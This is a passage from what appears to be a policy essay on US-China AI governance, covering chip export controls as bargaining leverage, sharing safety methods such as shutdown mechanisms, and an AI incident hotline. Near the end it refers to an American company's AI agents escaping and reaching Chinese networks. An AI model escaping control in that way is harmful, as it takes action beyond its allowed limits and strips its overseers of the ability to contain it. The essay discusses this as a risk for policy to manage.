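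For this to work, the United States must also be willing to hold back the penalty, or lift it, once China agrees. Access to advanced chips is the obvious thing to bargain with. But Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping export controls in place. If the controls stay whatever China does, they may lengthen the American lead, but they give China no reason to accept a deal. A government will therefore have trouble using the same chips both to stay ahead and to get an agreement.

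American threats may not be very believable at the moment. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington will lift a restriction in exchange for money.

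China can also retaliate. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) recounts an October 2025 truce in which the United States suspended a rule against exports to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies and China paused its retaliatory limits on rare earths. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of disrupted trade is now reshaping American chip controls. McFaul (2026) estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that full separation from China would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years.

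Pressure might also speed up some of the development it is meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders expected to lose access to chips next year, they would have a reason to buy as many as possible now and train their largest models early. A narrow threat, tied to a limit both sides can verify and paired with a clear offer, carries less of this risk than a general promise to hold China back. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks the fear that slowing down would let China win rests on a misreading of what Beijing can do. If Vagle is right, Washington has time to try the offer before making the threat.

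### Sharing safety methods

The other designs try to stop dangerous work from moving or growing abroad. Sharing safety methods makes the foreign work less dangerous, so it helps even when leakage is high. Suppose leakage is 30% and foreign work is four times as dangerous. A rule that cuts 10 units of work at home then adds 3 units abroad, which are as dangerous as 12 units at home, so total danger rises by 2. If shared methods halve the danger of foreign work, those 3 units add only 6, and total danger falls by 4.

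Sharing the methods would also make the work that rivals were already doing safer. If a rival was already doing 10 units of work, halving the danger of that work would remove as much danger as 20 domestic units pose, twice as much as the rule removed at home. Sharing could therefore reduce danger more than the rule does, if the rival used the methods.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the locks that stop anyone from arming an American weapon without a code, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, so the United States gave away little and became safer from an unauthorised Soviet launch.

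For AI, the same question is whether using a method would make the recipient's models more capable. Incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms mostly would not, while alignment techniques often would, much as Blomquist and colleagues found. Sharing can also cause other problems. A detailed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons might teach someone how to make one, and developers could train their models to pass any test whose questions they had seen. Governments could share how they design such tests and the overall results, but keep the questions secret. Better security for model weights would protect a Chinese model from theft but would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what China had built.

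Weaker regulators need different help, because a small country's government can't test a frontier model itself, and Lancieri and colleagues expect evasion where governments lack technical capacity. Such a government could accept test results from another country's safety institute and refuse models without them. Sharing results would be similar to helping the weakest member of a group build its dyke, and it would extend a market-access rule to more markets at little cost.

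Companies spread safety practices too. In his November essay, Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done so. This probably works best among companies that compete for the same staff, so it is more likely to influence OpenAI than a developer in Hangzhou.

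### What the United States and China have done since September

*Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that AI topped the agenda before Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. In November Trump travelled to China, and Bessent announced a dialogue on testing methods and serious incidents.

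None of these steps limits what either country may build. They resemble the agreement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats that agreement as a modest starting point. Agreements like this are easy to reach because neither government has to give up anything it wants.

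A hotline could still help. If an American company's agents escaped again and reached Chinese networks, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. It might also alert Chinese developers to a similar fault in their own systems. But each government has to trust the other to call, and either might prefer to hide an embarrassing incident.

The United States and China could test whether the dialogue works without exposing secrets. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so their evaluators could run the same tests on one and compare results. If they agreed on how dangerous it was, they would have a shared measure for a later agreement on limits. If they disagreed, they would at least learn why before a more powerful model made the question urgent.
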